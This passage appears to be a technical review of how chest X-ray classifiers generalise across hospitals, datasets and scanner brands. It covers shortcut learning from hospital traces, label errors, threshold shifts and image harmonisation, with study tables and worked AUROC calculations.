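Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate is about 30 times that of the other two datasets, and Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most of its images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's images were also labeled as showing pneumonia whenever the report mentioned it as a possibility.

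The table below gives the AUROC for pneumonia, always on patients the network had not trained on.

| Trained on | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | NIH and Mount Sinai patients pooled | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The study compares each network's score on images from its training hospitals with its score on images from other hospitals, which gives five comparisons. In three of them the external score was significantly lower: the NIH network at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network at the NIH, and the joint network at Indiana. The two single-hospital networks also scored a little lower at Indiana than at their training hospitals, but chance could explain those drops. Indiana has only 39 images labelled with pneumonia, so a real drop there could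 easily go undetected.

The joint network's fall from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 at Indiana probably reflects an unusually high pooled score rather than worse performance at a new hospital. The pooled set combines patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and the same network scored far lower on each group alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its Indiana score is higher than both of these, and higher than either single-hospital network scored at Indiana.

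### What a model gains from the hospital alone

Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 images each, one per patient. Pneumonia appears in 30% of hospital A's images and 3% of hospital B's, so 330 patients have pneumonia (300 from A and 30 from B) and 1,670 do not (700 from A and 970 from B). A model that recognises only the hospital gives every image from A the same score and every image from B the same lower score.

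There are 330 × 1,670 = 551,100 pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. The model ranks 291,000 of them correctly because the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and 21,000 wrongly because the ill patient comes from B and the healthy one from A. In the remaining 239,100, both patients come from the same hospital and have equal scores, so each pair counts as half correct.

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{291{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 239{,}100}{551{,}100} \approx 0.745$$

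A model that ranks chest X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate uses no information about the lungs, and its AUROC within each hospital is 0.5. When Zech and colleagues ranked their pooled test images this way, the AUROC was 0.861.

A network that reads the image and also recognises the hospital does even better on the pooled images. If its scores follow the normal distributions used earlier, with an AUROC of 0.80 inside each hospital, and it adjusts each score correctly for that hospital's prevalence, its pooled AUROC is 0.88. But a single threshold that detects 80% of all the ill patients detects 87% of those at hospital A and about 14% of those at hospital B (four of the 30).

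To test whether networks do this, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In each cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, so every network had the same number of cases to learn from. Only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The hospital-only column below gives the result of the calculation above for each split.

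| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from the hospital alone | Network, both hospitals pooled | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as on images from those hospitals. A roughly tenfold difference (9% against 1%) raised the pooled score and lowered the Indiana score, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. The higher pooled scores are strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The evidence that this hurt performance at Indiana is weaker, because the interval around each Indiana score extends about 0.09 on either side and all five scores rely on the same 39 pneumonia images.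 The significance tests also compared each network's pooled score with its Indiana score, and did not compare the unbalanced networks with the balanced one at Indiana.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left and right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital system without them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

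Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem, because images can also reveal which department they came from. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers later worked out that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

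### Naming the dataset

The four large public datasets are just as easy to tell apart. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, adapted "Name That Dataset", a test computer vision researchers devised in 2011 for photograph collections. They took 100,000 frontal images each from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, converted them to the same file format and size, and trained networks to identify the source dataset. They then repeated the test with more and more of the image removed. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for ResNet-50, their best network. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

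| What the network received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, with black squares over the top corners | 99.3 |
| Lung and heart tissue only | 99.0 |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6 |
| Filled-in shapes of the organs | 86.6 |
| Cropped image, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Cropped image, every pixel shuffled | 62.5 |

Covering the corners removes most printed markers, so printed text cannot be the main clue. Shuffling the patches destroys the anatomy but leaves the fine texture, and it barely changed the score. The network did far better than chance even when every pixel was shuffled, which leaves only the mix of grey levels. Shrinking the cropped images to 32 by 32 pixels still gave a score of 93.7. The outlines probably reveal the source through differences in framing, since the lungs fill about 33% of the average PadChest image and 26% of the average CheXpert image.

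Dack and Dai mixed PA and AP images, so the share of bedside X-rays in each dataset could have helped their networks. It cannot have been essential, because Rafferty and colleagues repeated the test with PA images only and reached an F1 of 0.993 with a DenseNet-161. Patient differences cannot explain scores this high either, because all four datasets include people of the same age and with the same disease. The remaining explanations are the machine, the image processing, and whatever each dataset's builders did to the files before release.

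Neither experiment included a diagnostic model. Detecting these traces helps a network trained to identify the source, but it helps a network trained to detect pneumonia only if pneumonia rates differ between the sources in its training data. If the network trains on one dataset, a trace that all the images share cannot help it. These experiments show that the images contain traces a model could use, but other tests are needed to show whether a diagnostic model uses them.

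In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on images from one hospital with networks trained on images from two. They trained DenseNet-121 on each of four datasets and on each pair of them, for nine labels, and tested every network on images from two hospitals. They divided each test set into four groups (ill and healthy patients at each hospital) and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding a second hospital's images lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though half of the test images came from the added hospital. When they kept the total number of training images constant, it fell in 51% of settings.

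If the network uses the hospital as a shortcut, it should improve for ill patients where the disease is common and for healthy patients where it is rare, and get worse for everyone else. This happened in 37 of the 47 settings. A network that had become more reluctant to call anyone ill would instead make more errors for ill patients at both hospitals, so the result is good evidence of the shortcut. Extra data nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely on the hospital more when the disease is hard to see. The pneumonia networks were poor to begin with, with a median accuracy of 0.16 in the worst group.

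### Tests between public datasets

*Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019) was an early study that trained a network on each of four large datasets and tested it on the other three. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, did the same with more findings and several relabelled sets. Models for an enlarged heart, edema and effusion transferred best. Models for pneumonia transferred poorly to and from ChestX-ray14, and models for "infiltration" transferred worst.

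Rafferty and colleagues trained seven kinds of network on each of the four large datasets, using PA images and six labels, and tested each trained network on all four. The AUROCs for DenseNet-161 are typical.

| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
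| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Many of the external scores are close to chance, much worse than other researchers have found with the same data. When Glocker and colleagues tested their MIMIC-CXR network on CheXpert, its AUROC for "No Finding" was 0.85 to 0.88 in every race and sex group, compared with 0.87 to 0.88 for the network trained on CheXpert. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, 2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14. Its average AUROC over eight findings was 0.857 on its own test set and 0.824 on 720 Stanford images labelled by radiologists. By comparison, the DenseNet-161 that Rafferty and colleagues trained scored 0.516 on Stanford images.

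Rafferty and colleagues' scores also vary strangely between networks. Of those trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNeXt-101 scored 0.543, while ResNet-101 scored 0.880, higher than its score on CheXpert itself. Something in the image preparation or training probably made these networks unusually fragile. The results show that external performance can collapse, but they are a poor guide to how much it usually falls.

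In both studies, thresholds set at one hospital worked poorly at others. Rafferty and colleagues set each threshold on the training hospital's validation images and kept it for the other hospitals, where many networks then called nearly every image positive. The ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity (the share of images without the finding that it calls negative) of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, describes a milder version of this pattern, with sensitivity above 85% in most external tests and specificity losses of up to 24%.

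Chapagai and colleagues found an error in the other direction. At the threshold that suited the NIH images, their DenseNet-121 detected 42% of the edema cases from the NIH but only one of the 121 from Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford images reasonably well for edema, with an AUROC of 0.83, so a new threshold would have recovered much of the lost sensitivity. Sensitivity rose for some other findings.

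A hospital without labelled images of its own cannot choose a new threshold, so another way to spot wrong answers would help. Between 47% and 66% of the positive calls in this study were false. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed to a score, could identify these errors. Adding a heatmap measure to the model's confidence raised the AUROC for spotting errors by at most 0.011. Confidence was more useful, since keeping only the more confident half of the positive calls cut the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points at every hospital.

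### Wrong labels in the test set

Rafferty and colleagues asked two board-certified radiologists to check the mined labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images from each dataset for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. They agreed with 35% and 15% of the CheXpert pneumonia labels.

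Much of this disagreement seems to come from the software that extracted labels from the reports. At least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist. Some of the disagreement has other causes. The researchers had renamed the datasets' "lung lesion" label "lung cancer", although many lesions are not cancer, and this label had among the lowest agreement. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Because every label got 20 images, the overall percentages do not estimate the error rate in the full datasets.

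Wrong positive labels lower a model's measured AUROC in a predictable way. Suppose a share $q$ of the images labelled positive really show the finding, and the rest look like any other negative image. A model whose true AUROC is $A$ then has a measured AUROC of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = qA + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$$

If $A = 0.85$ and half of the positive labels are wrong, the measured value is about 0.68. Label errors like these could explain a large drop between hospitals, but not the near-chance scores in the table above.

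### A veterans' hospital in Boston

Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, took a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, and tested it on images from a very different kind of hospital, the Boston site of the Veterans Health Administration, the US public healthcare system for veterans. The test set had 259,361 images of 35,771 outpatients, taken from 2010 to 2022, and 93% of the patients were men.

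AUROC was lower than on held-out MIMIC-CXR patients for ten of the 14 labels and higher for four, with an average fall of about 0.04. It rose from 0.894 to 0.920 for effusion and fell from 0.713 to 0.683 for pneumonia. Only the falls for support devices (0.876 to 0.793) and for a widened cardiomediastinum, the outline of the heart and the structures around it (0.727 to 0.519), were statistically significant. The held-out MIMIC-CXR set has only 293 patients, so the study could have missed a real fall of several hundredths for other labels.

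For some findings, the labelling software affected the AUROC more than the hospital did. Chandrashekar and colleagues labelled the veterans' reports twice, with the CheXpert rules and with CheXbert, a later neural network. For an enlarged heart, the AUROC was 0.753 with the CheXpert labels and 0.862 with CheXbert's, although the images and the model's scores were identical. Moving from MIMIC-CXR to the veterans had lowered the AUROC by only 0.04. For pneumonia, the choice of software changed the AUROC from 0.683 to 0.755.

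The year of the X-ray made more difference to performance than any other characteristic examined, including age, sex and view. AUROC fell for nearly every label in images from 2020 to 2022. The model was trained on images from 2011 to 2016, and newer machines or changes in practice may have made the later images less like the training images. The pandemic also changed who came to hospital, and perhaps how radiologists wrote their reports. The study cannot separate these explanations, but it suggests that if a hospital tests a model only once, before installing it, the result may not hold in later years.

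### Countries absent from the training data

A model can score higher on images from another country than on images from its training hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tested their NIH-trained network on 3,000 images from the Hanoi dataset VinDr-CXR. Across ten findings, its AUROC rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. They attribute the rise to cleaner labels, since radiologists labeled the Hanoi images and software labeled the NIH images. By the formula above, the whole difference would arise if about one in six positive labels at the NIH were wrong. The Hanoi images may also be easier to read, because they are all PA views, whereas 38% of the NIH test images are AP.

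Results from Brazil are harder to interpret. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* describes RayDINO, a foundation model for X-rays. Classifiers built on RayDINO had AUROCs on the Brazilian dataset BRAX of 0.783 when trained on CheXpert and 0.789 when trained on MIMIC-CXR, both more than 0.02 above the next-best model. The paper presents this as robustness to patients' origins, but the hospital, the machines and the language of the reports also differed from those in the training data.

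In *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, a network was trained to tell drug-resistant from drug-sensitive tuberculosis in X-rays from several countries. Its AUROC was 0.79 in cross-validation on images from all the countries, but 0.65 on a country left out of training. The same kind of network could also identify the country an image came from, and further tests indicated that its decisions depended on artefacts in the images. If resistant cases come mostly from certain countries, the network could use country as a shortcut, just as a network could use hospital in the two-hospital example. The researchers had enough data to leave out only one country, so the size of the drop is uncertain. COVID-19 models, whose images of ill and healthy people often came from different places, failed in a similar way.

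Cohen and colleagues argue against responding to such a drop by adding images from the new hospital to the training data. They say a model trained this way probably learns the local radiologists' labelling habits and does not get better at reading X-rays. *Local Adaptation Improves Accuracy of Deep Learning Model* (2020) recommends adding local images. It compares a network trained on X-rays from other countries with one also trained on images from Thai hospitals, and reports that the second made screening in Thailand 46% more efficient. A follow-up, *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), tests models across a network of Thai hospitals instead of at a single centre.

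The two sides could both be right about their data. If the local labels differ because radiologists there use a word differently, a model that adopts their usage will be more useful to them, though no better at finding disease. If the local labels are wrong, the model will only learn the mistakes. Distinguishing the two cases requires a test set that experts have labelled independently.

### Separating the causes of a drop

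The possible causes affect the results in different ways. The table assumes that the model and its threshold stay the same and only one thing changes.

| What changes at the new hospital | AUROC | Sensitivity and FPR | Share of positive calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Same | Same | Changes |
| Patients, with milder or more complicated disease | Usually changes | Usually change | Usually changes |
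| Acquisition | May fall | May change a lot, even if AUROC does not | Usually changes |
| Labels | Measured value changes | Measured values change | Measured value changes |

Sensitivity fell from 42% to under 1%. Edema was far more common in the Stanford images that Chapagai and colleagues used (17%) than in the NIH images (2%), but that difference cannot alone explain the drop. The cause must lie in the images, the patients or the labels. Of the Stanford images with a recorded view, 84% were anteroposterior (AP).

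Measures that depend on prevalence can make an external test look easier than it was. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on rare findings, every team scored higher on an external set of NIH images than on the Spanish images from the competition's main source. The measure was mean average precision, on which guessing gives a score for each finding roughly equal to its prevalence. The external set had 79 images, and 35% of them showed scoliosis (a curved spine). Guessing would score about 0.35 for scoliosis there, but about 0.01 in a set where 1% of images showed it. The organisers warn against concluding that the models had solved the problem of working at new hospitals.

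Testing two models on the same images can isolate a cause. Glocker and colleagues did this when they swapped CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so any difference between the two models' scores has to come from the training data. Zech and colleagues varied only the prevalence at each training hospital, and Chandrashekar and colleagues varied only the labelling software.

Cohen and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test set to try to rule out thresholds as the cause of differences in performance. They argued that the remaining differences came mostly from labels, not images, because more than half of the findings transferred well, and they expected unfamiliar images to worsen performance on every finding. That argument is not conclusive, because a change in contrast might hide a faint pneumonia but leave an enlarged heart as obvious as before. Their evidence from relabelled images is stronger.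 Where other groups had relabelled NIH images, agreement with the original positive labels was generally poor, with an F1 score as low as 10% for pneumonia.

A hospital usually has plenty of X-rays and no labels for them. It can still estimate the prevalence of a finding if it assumes that the model's sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$ are the same as before. If the model calls a share $c$ of the images positive, the prevalence is

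$$\pi = \frac{c - f}{s - f}$$

If a model with a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 20% calls 42% of the new images positive, the estimated prevalence is 40%. The method in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses this kind of estimate. It first checks whether the new images and the model's scores for them differ significantly from the old ones, then adjusts for the estimated prevalence and checks again. If the differences disappear, the method attributes them to prevalence. If some remain, the images must have changed, and the method compares the model's scores before and after the adjustment to decide whether prevalence changed too. Because it uses no labels from the new hospital, it cannot detect whether radiologists there use a term differently.

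*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates a change of scanner or of patients in existing images, measures how much a model's performance falls, and compares this with the real fall on PadChest images. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the real change for every combination of model and scanner, and for 83% of combinations involving a change of patients. When several things changed together, the correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.95.

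## Measurements of the effect of scanner brand and machine type

Testing an AI model at a new hospital changes the X-ray machine, and usually the patients, radiologists and labels too. A few studies have tried to isolate the machine's effect by comparing brands within one hospital or the same machine model across two hospitals.

An X-ray machine can cause a model to make errors in two ways. An unfamiliar machine produces images unlike any in the training data, so the model performs poorly on them. A confounded machine supplied training images mostly from sicker or healthier patients, so the model uses the machine's visual traces to predict disease. Most of the experiments below trained models on images from a single brand, so brand could not help predict the label, and the results measure only the effect of unfamiliarity.

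### What differs between machines

Raising the generator's voltage gives the X-ray photons more energy, which changes the contrast of the image. Rays that scatter inside the patient blur the image, and some machines have a grid that stops many of them. Mobile generators have less power than stationary ones, so their images are noisier. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes these effects and the processing that each manufacturer applies before producing the DICOM file.

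Machines also differ in their response function, the rule that turns exposure into pixel values. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024), the Fujifilm and Carestream machines have a logarithmic response and the General Electric (GE) machine has a linear one. Researchers usually rescale each image to a common range before training, but this does not remove the difference. The table shows three points in an image with exposures of 1, 10 and 100 units.

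| Exposure | Linear response, rescaled to 0–1 | Logarithmic response, rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

The middle point is almost at the end of the scale on one machine and halfway along it on the other. Z-score normalisation, which subtracts the image's mean and divides by its standard deviation, also fails because it can shift and stretch the scale but not bend it. Shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine noise but does not change the tone curve.

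Histogram equalisation works better because it replaces each grey level with its rank, and the three points have the same order on both machines. It cannot undo noise or edge sharpening that depends on a pixel's neighbours. CT has less of this problem because its scanners share a calibrated scale. X-ray has no such standard, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*.

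### Two manufacturers at one Brazilian hospital

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses seven public datasets, chosen because they record the scanner's manufacturer and have enough images for training. Six are CT or MRI. The only X-ray dataset is BRAX, which identifies manufacturers by code number, and the study compares manufacturers 3 and 5.

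They trained a DenseNet-121 on images from one of two manufacturers to detect an enlarged heart, then tested it on other patients' images from both. They normalised all images by z-score and ran the experiment ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the AUROC over the ten runs.

| Trained on | Tested on manufacturer 3 | Tested on manufacturer 5 |
|---|---|---|
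| Manufacturer 3 | 0.898 ± 0.042 | 0.880 ± 0.030 |
| Manufacturer 5 | 0.801 ± 0.071 | 0.917 ± 0.071 |

The performance of the model trained on manufacturer 5 fell by 0.116 on manufacturer 3's images, while that of the model trained on manufacturer 3 fell by only 0.018 on manufacturer 5's. These drops partly reflect how hard each set of test images is. Comparing the two models on the same images removes this effect. The model trained on the other brand was 0.097 worse on manufacturer 3's images and 0.037 worse on manufacturer 5's, so the asymmetry remains in these data but is smaller than the first comparison suggests.

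Both scores had a standard deviation of 0.071 across runs. If they varied independently, the fall in a single run would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so one run could easily have shown no fall. The standard error of the average fall over ten runs is about 0.03, so the fall of 0.116 is fairly convincing, but the fall of 0.018 could be due to chance. Ten runs on one archive are also weak evidence of how the same two brands would compare at another hospital.

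The model trained on images from manufacturer 3 may have transferred better because those images were more numerous or more varied, but Guo and colleagues do not give the number of images from each manufacturer.

Some of the effect may come from differences in patients and views rather than from the machines. If one manufacturer supplied São Paulo's portable units, its images would be mostly AP views of sicker patients, in which the heart looks larger. That would make it hard to isolate the manufacturer's effect using enlarged hearts. Guo and colleagues do not describe matching the two sets by view, age or sex, although BRAX records all three for most images. Nobody outside the hospital can check whether it switched manufacturers over the years, because the released dates are fictitious.

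### One machine model at two hospitals

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues had an unusual advantage because two hospitals in Cantabria, Spain, owned the same model of Fujifilm X-ray machine. They trained VGG16, an older neural network, on 300 Fujifilm images from hospital 1 to separate COVID-19 patients from healthy controls. Each test set had 94 images, half of them from COVID-19 patients.

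| Test images | Different from the training images | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, hospital 2 | Hospital | 0.098 |
| Carestream, hospital 2 | Hospital and image processing | 0.189 |
| GE, hospital 2 | Hospital, image processing and response function | 0.335 |

The model's performance fell to chance on the GE images. Pixel values had only been rescaled to between 0 and 1, which cannot make a linear response match a logarithmic one.

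By subtraction, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues attribute an AUROC loss of 0.091 to image processing and 0.146 to the response function. The drop on GE images is too large to be chance, but the smaller steps are less certain. With 47 ill and 47 healthy patients, an AUROC near 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.10, so two test sets could differ by 0.09 because they included different patients. The study's interval for the processing step, 0.042 to 0.135, looks too narrow. GE and Carestream machines also differ in their processing, so the last step does not isolate the response function. A network trained on 300 images may be more fragile than one trained on 100,000.

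When 98 of the 300 training images came from the unfamiliar brand, GE, the AUROC on hospital 1's Fujifilm images fell by 0.080. Taking half of the training images from the other hospital's Fujifilm machine made no significant difference.

### One training machine and six others

Shin and colleagues trained a network to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using 5,763 images from one digital radiography system at Vietnam's National Lung Hospital. They tested it on images from six other places, four of them in Indonesia. The table shows three of the several ways they prepared the images. The baseline had no special preparation, and the last column is their own method.

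| Test images | Detector | Patients | Baseline | Histogram equalisation | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, training machine | Digital | 1,278 | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Indonesia, hospital 1 | Digital | 1,909 | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.948 |
| Shenzhen, China | Digital | 662 | 0.908 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Indonesia, hospital 2 | Computed radiography | 227 | 0.899 | 0.933 | 0.945 |
| Indonesia, hospital 3 | Computed radiography | 356 | 0.658 | 0.917 | 0.944 |
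| Montgomery, US | Computed radiography | 138 | 0.918 | 0.966 | 0.977 |
| Indonesia, hospital 4 | Computed radiography, mobile | 204 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.949 |

The method first stretches each image's grey levels and sets the lower limit to the lowest value inside the lungs. During training, it also randomly alters images to imitate other machines. Raising every pixel value $v$ to a power, $v^\gamma$, imitates a change in voltage. Blurring or sharpening the image with a filter imitates differences in scatter, and adding noise imitates the detector's electronics.

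The fall to 0.658 is an outlier. On the other five external datasets, the baseline's score fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Three of the four computed radiography systems scored about 0.90 or higher, so detector type alone does not explain the outlier.

Each machine was at a different hospital with different patients. The Vietnamese patients had symptoms, and 79% of their test images were abnormal, while the Indonesian images came from routine check-ups. But changing how the images were prepared raised the AUROC from 0.658 to 0.944 on the same 356 patients and labels, so most of the fall in AUROC must have come from the appearance of the images.

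Histogram equalisation alone recovered most of the lost performance, reaching 0.917. This suggests that the main problem at that hospital was a different tone curve or grey range. Shin and colleagues did not test their grey-level step without the simulated changes, so the simulation's contribution is unknown. They also used raw pixel values without applying the display window, a setting in the DICOM file that sets which grey levels are shown. Applying it might have prevented part of the collapse. On images from one brand of mammography machine, Lu and colleagues raised a classifier's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.80 by applying the window alone.

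The method produced a small gain on the large public datasets, from 0.822 to 0.832 on CheXpert. Most authors work for RadiSen, a South Korean company.

### Scores that shift with the brand

Lu and colleagues measured precision, the share of positive calls that are right, in a pneumonia dataset that lacked usable manufacturer labels. They inferred the brand from the distance between pixels, treating images with a spacing of 0.143 as one brand and those with 0.171 as another.

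A classifier trained on the 0.143 images had a sensitivity of 74% and a precision of 75% on that brand. On the other brand, sensitivity rose to 97% and precision fell to 55%. Each test set had 100 images with pneumonia and 100 without, which means the false positive rate rose from about 24% to 78%.

They then trained a small network to correct the unfamiliar images with one tone curve for the whole image, built up in repeated steps:

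$$I_n = I_{n-1} + \alpha_n I_{n-1}(1 - I_{n-1})$$

Here $I$ is a pixel value between 0 and 1, and the network sets each $\alpha_n$ between −1 and 1. Pixels at 0 and 1 keep their values, and the greys between them change. For example, $\alpha = 0.5$ changes a pixel from 0.5 to 0.625. The curve cannot add or erase a local pattern, so it cannot hide a shortcut that lies in the fine detail. After the correction, sensitivity on the unfamiliar brand was 73% and precision was 71%, which implies a false positive rate of about 30%.

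If the scores follow the normal distributions used earlier, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83 on the familiar brand, 0.78 on the unfamiliar one, and 0.79 after the correction. So the change of brand mostly raised the scores, and the tone curve mostly lowered them again. A new decision threshold might have worked nearly as well. Lu and colleagues also needed 800 labelled images from the unfamiliar brand to train the correction.

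### Several machines in the training data

The machine seems to matter less when the training data include every type in use. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) evaluated a model trained at the University of Chicago on images from portable and fixed units. Among 5,893 later patients, nearly all portable images came from Canon machines and most fixed ones from GE. The AUROC was 0.68 on portable images and 0.69 on fixed ones, although the two groups also differed in view.

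The same model had scored 0.76 on its original test set, but it scored 0.67 on the later patients. Both sets came from the same hospital and the same kinds of machine. Restricting the later patients to the original dates did not close the gap, and neither vaccination nor disease severity explained it. Since a score can fall by 0.09 on the same kinds of machine, a single fall of that size in the brand comparisons may not be due to the scanner brand.

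In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used PadChest's adult PA images, which come from two scanners, Philips and Imaging. Pneumonia models built on one common kind of pretraining did substantially worse on images from the Imaging scanner, even though the training data included images from that scanner.

They then trained a generator to redraw each X-ray as if the other scanner had made it, and pretrained a new network to give the real and redrawn versions similar features. The gap between the scanners became much smaller. The redrawing is meant to keep the patient the same, so this is evidence that the images' appearance caused part of the gap. But the generator learned how the scanners' images differ from PadChest itself, so if the two scanners served different kinds of patients, it may have learned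 some of that difference too.

*Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses a similar generator to make three versions of a chest X-ray: one with only the scanner changed, one with only a pleural effusion added or removed, and one with both changed. Researchers could also use images like these to test whether a diagnostic model's score changes when only the scanner changes.

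### When the machine predicts the disease

Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine only in intensive care, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and its fixed machine only for outpatients, 5% of whom have it. A network trained on that hospital's images can learn to tell the machines apart and associate each with its pneumonia rate. If the lungs in an image gave no evidence either way, the network would estimate a 30% chance of pneumonia for an image from the portable machine and 5% for one from the fixed machine.

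The table assumes that the network, using the lungs alone, has an AUROC of 0.80 and the same normal score distributions on either machine. It also assumes that the hospital flags every image with an estimated chance of at least 25%. Each row has 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Machine | Pneumonia cases flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Portable | 237 of 300 | 245 of 700 |
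| Outpatients | Fixed | 8 of 50 | 15 of 950 |
| Outpatients | Portable | 39 of 50 | 333 of 950 |
| Intensive care | New unit whose images look like the fixed unit's | 51 of 300 | 11 of 700 |

If the hospital starts using the portable unit for outpatients who cannot stand, false alarms among them rise from 15 to 333 per 1,000. If it buys a new unit for intensive care, the model flags 51 cases of pneumonia there instead of 237. All of these images resemble ones the model was trained on. A test on images from before either change would not reveal the problem.

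Zhang, Griner and colleagues (*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, 2023) looked for this kind of link in COVID-19 datasets. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, split them randomly in half, and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only contrast, since neither half showed disease. They trained a similar network on sharpness.

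Before using these networks, the researchers checked them on a private dataset from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the COVID-19 patients and the controls came from the same hospitals over the same months. The contrast and sharpness networks did little better than guessing, as expected. When the researchers altered the images of one group, the networks separated the groups perfectly.

On COVIDx, a public dataset, the sharpness and contrast networks separated COVID-19 patients from other patients with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.81, respectively, although neither was trained on COVID-19 diagnoses. On three datasets that medical teams had assembled, both networks had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

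A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other datasets. A model trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUROC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others. The pattern fits shortcut learning, but the COVIDx model may have relied on something other than contrast and sharpness. Zhang and colleagues also did not trace the differences in COVIDx to particular machines, and other factors, such as file conversion, can change contrast.

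The contrast network also distinguished synthetic chest X-rays from real ones almost perfectly. Adding synthetic images to a training set could therefore create a new shortcut if most of them showed the disease.

### Datasets that record the manufacturer

Of the seven datasets described at the start, only PadChest and BRAX list the manufacturer for each image. Linking a brand to disease in the others requires a proxy for manufacturer, such as the pixel spacing that Lu and colleagues used.

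A newer American dataset, ReXGradient-160K, records the manufacturer and covers 79 sites in three health systems. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran 20,000 of its images through 18 public foundation models and trained a linear classifier on the features. The classifier correctly identified the manufacturer, out of 15, for 86% of images, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one. It identified the institution, out of 37, for only 47%, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common institution.

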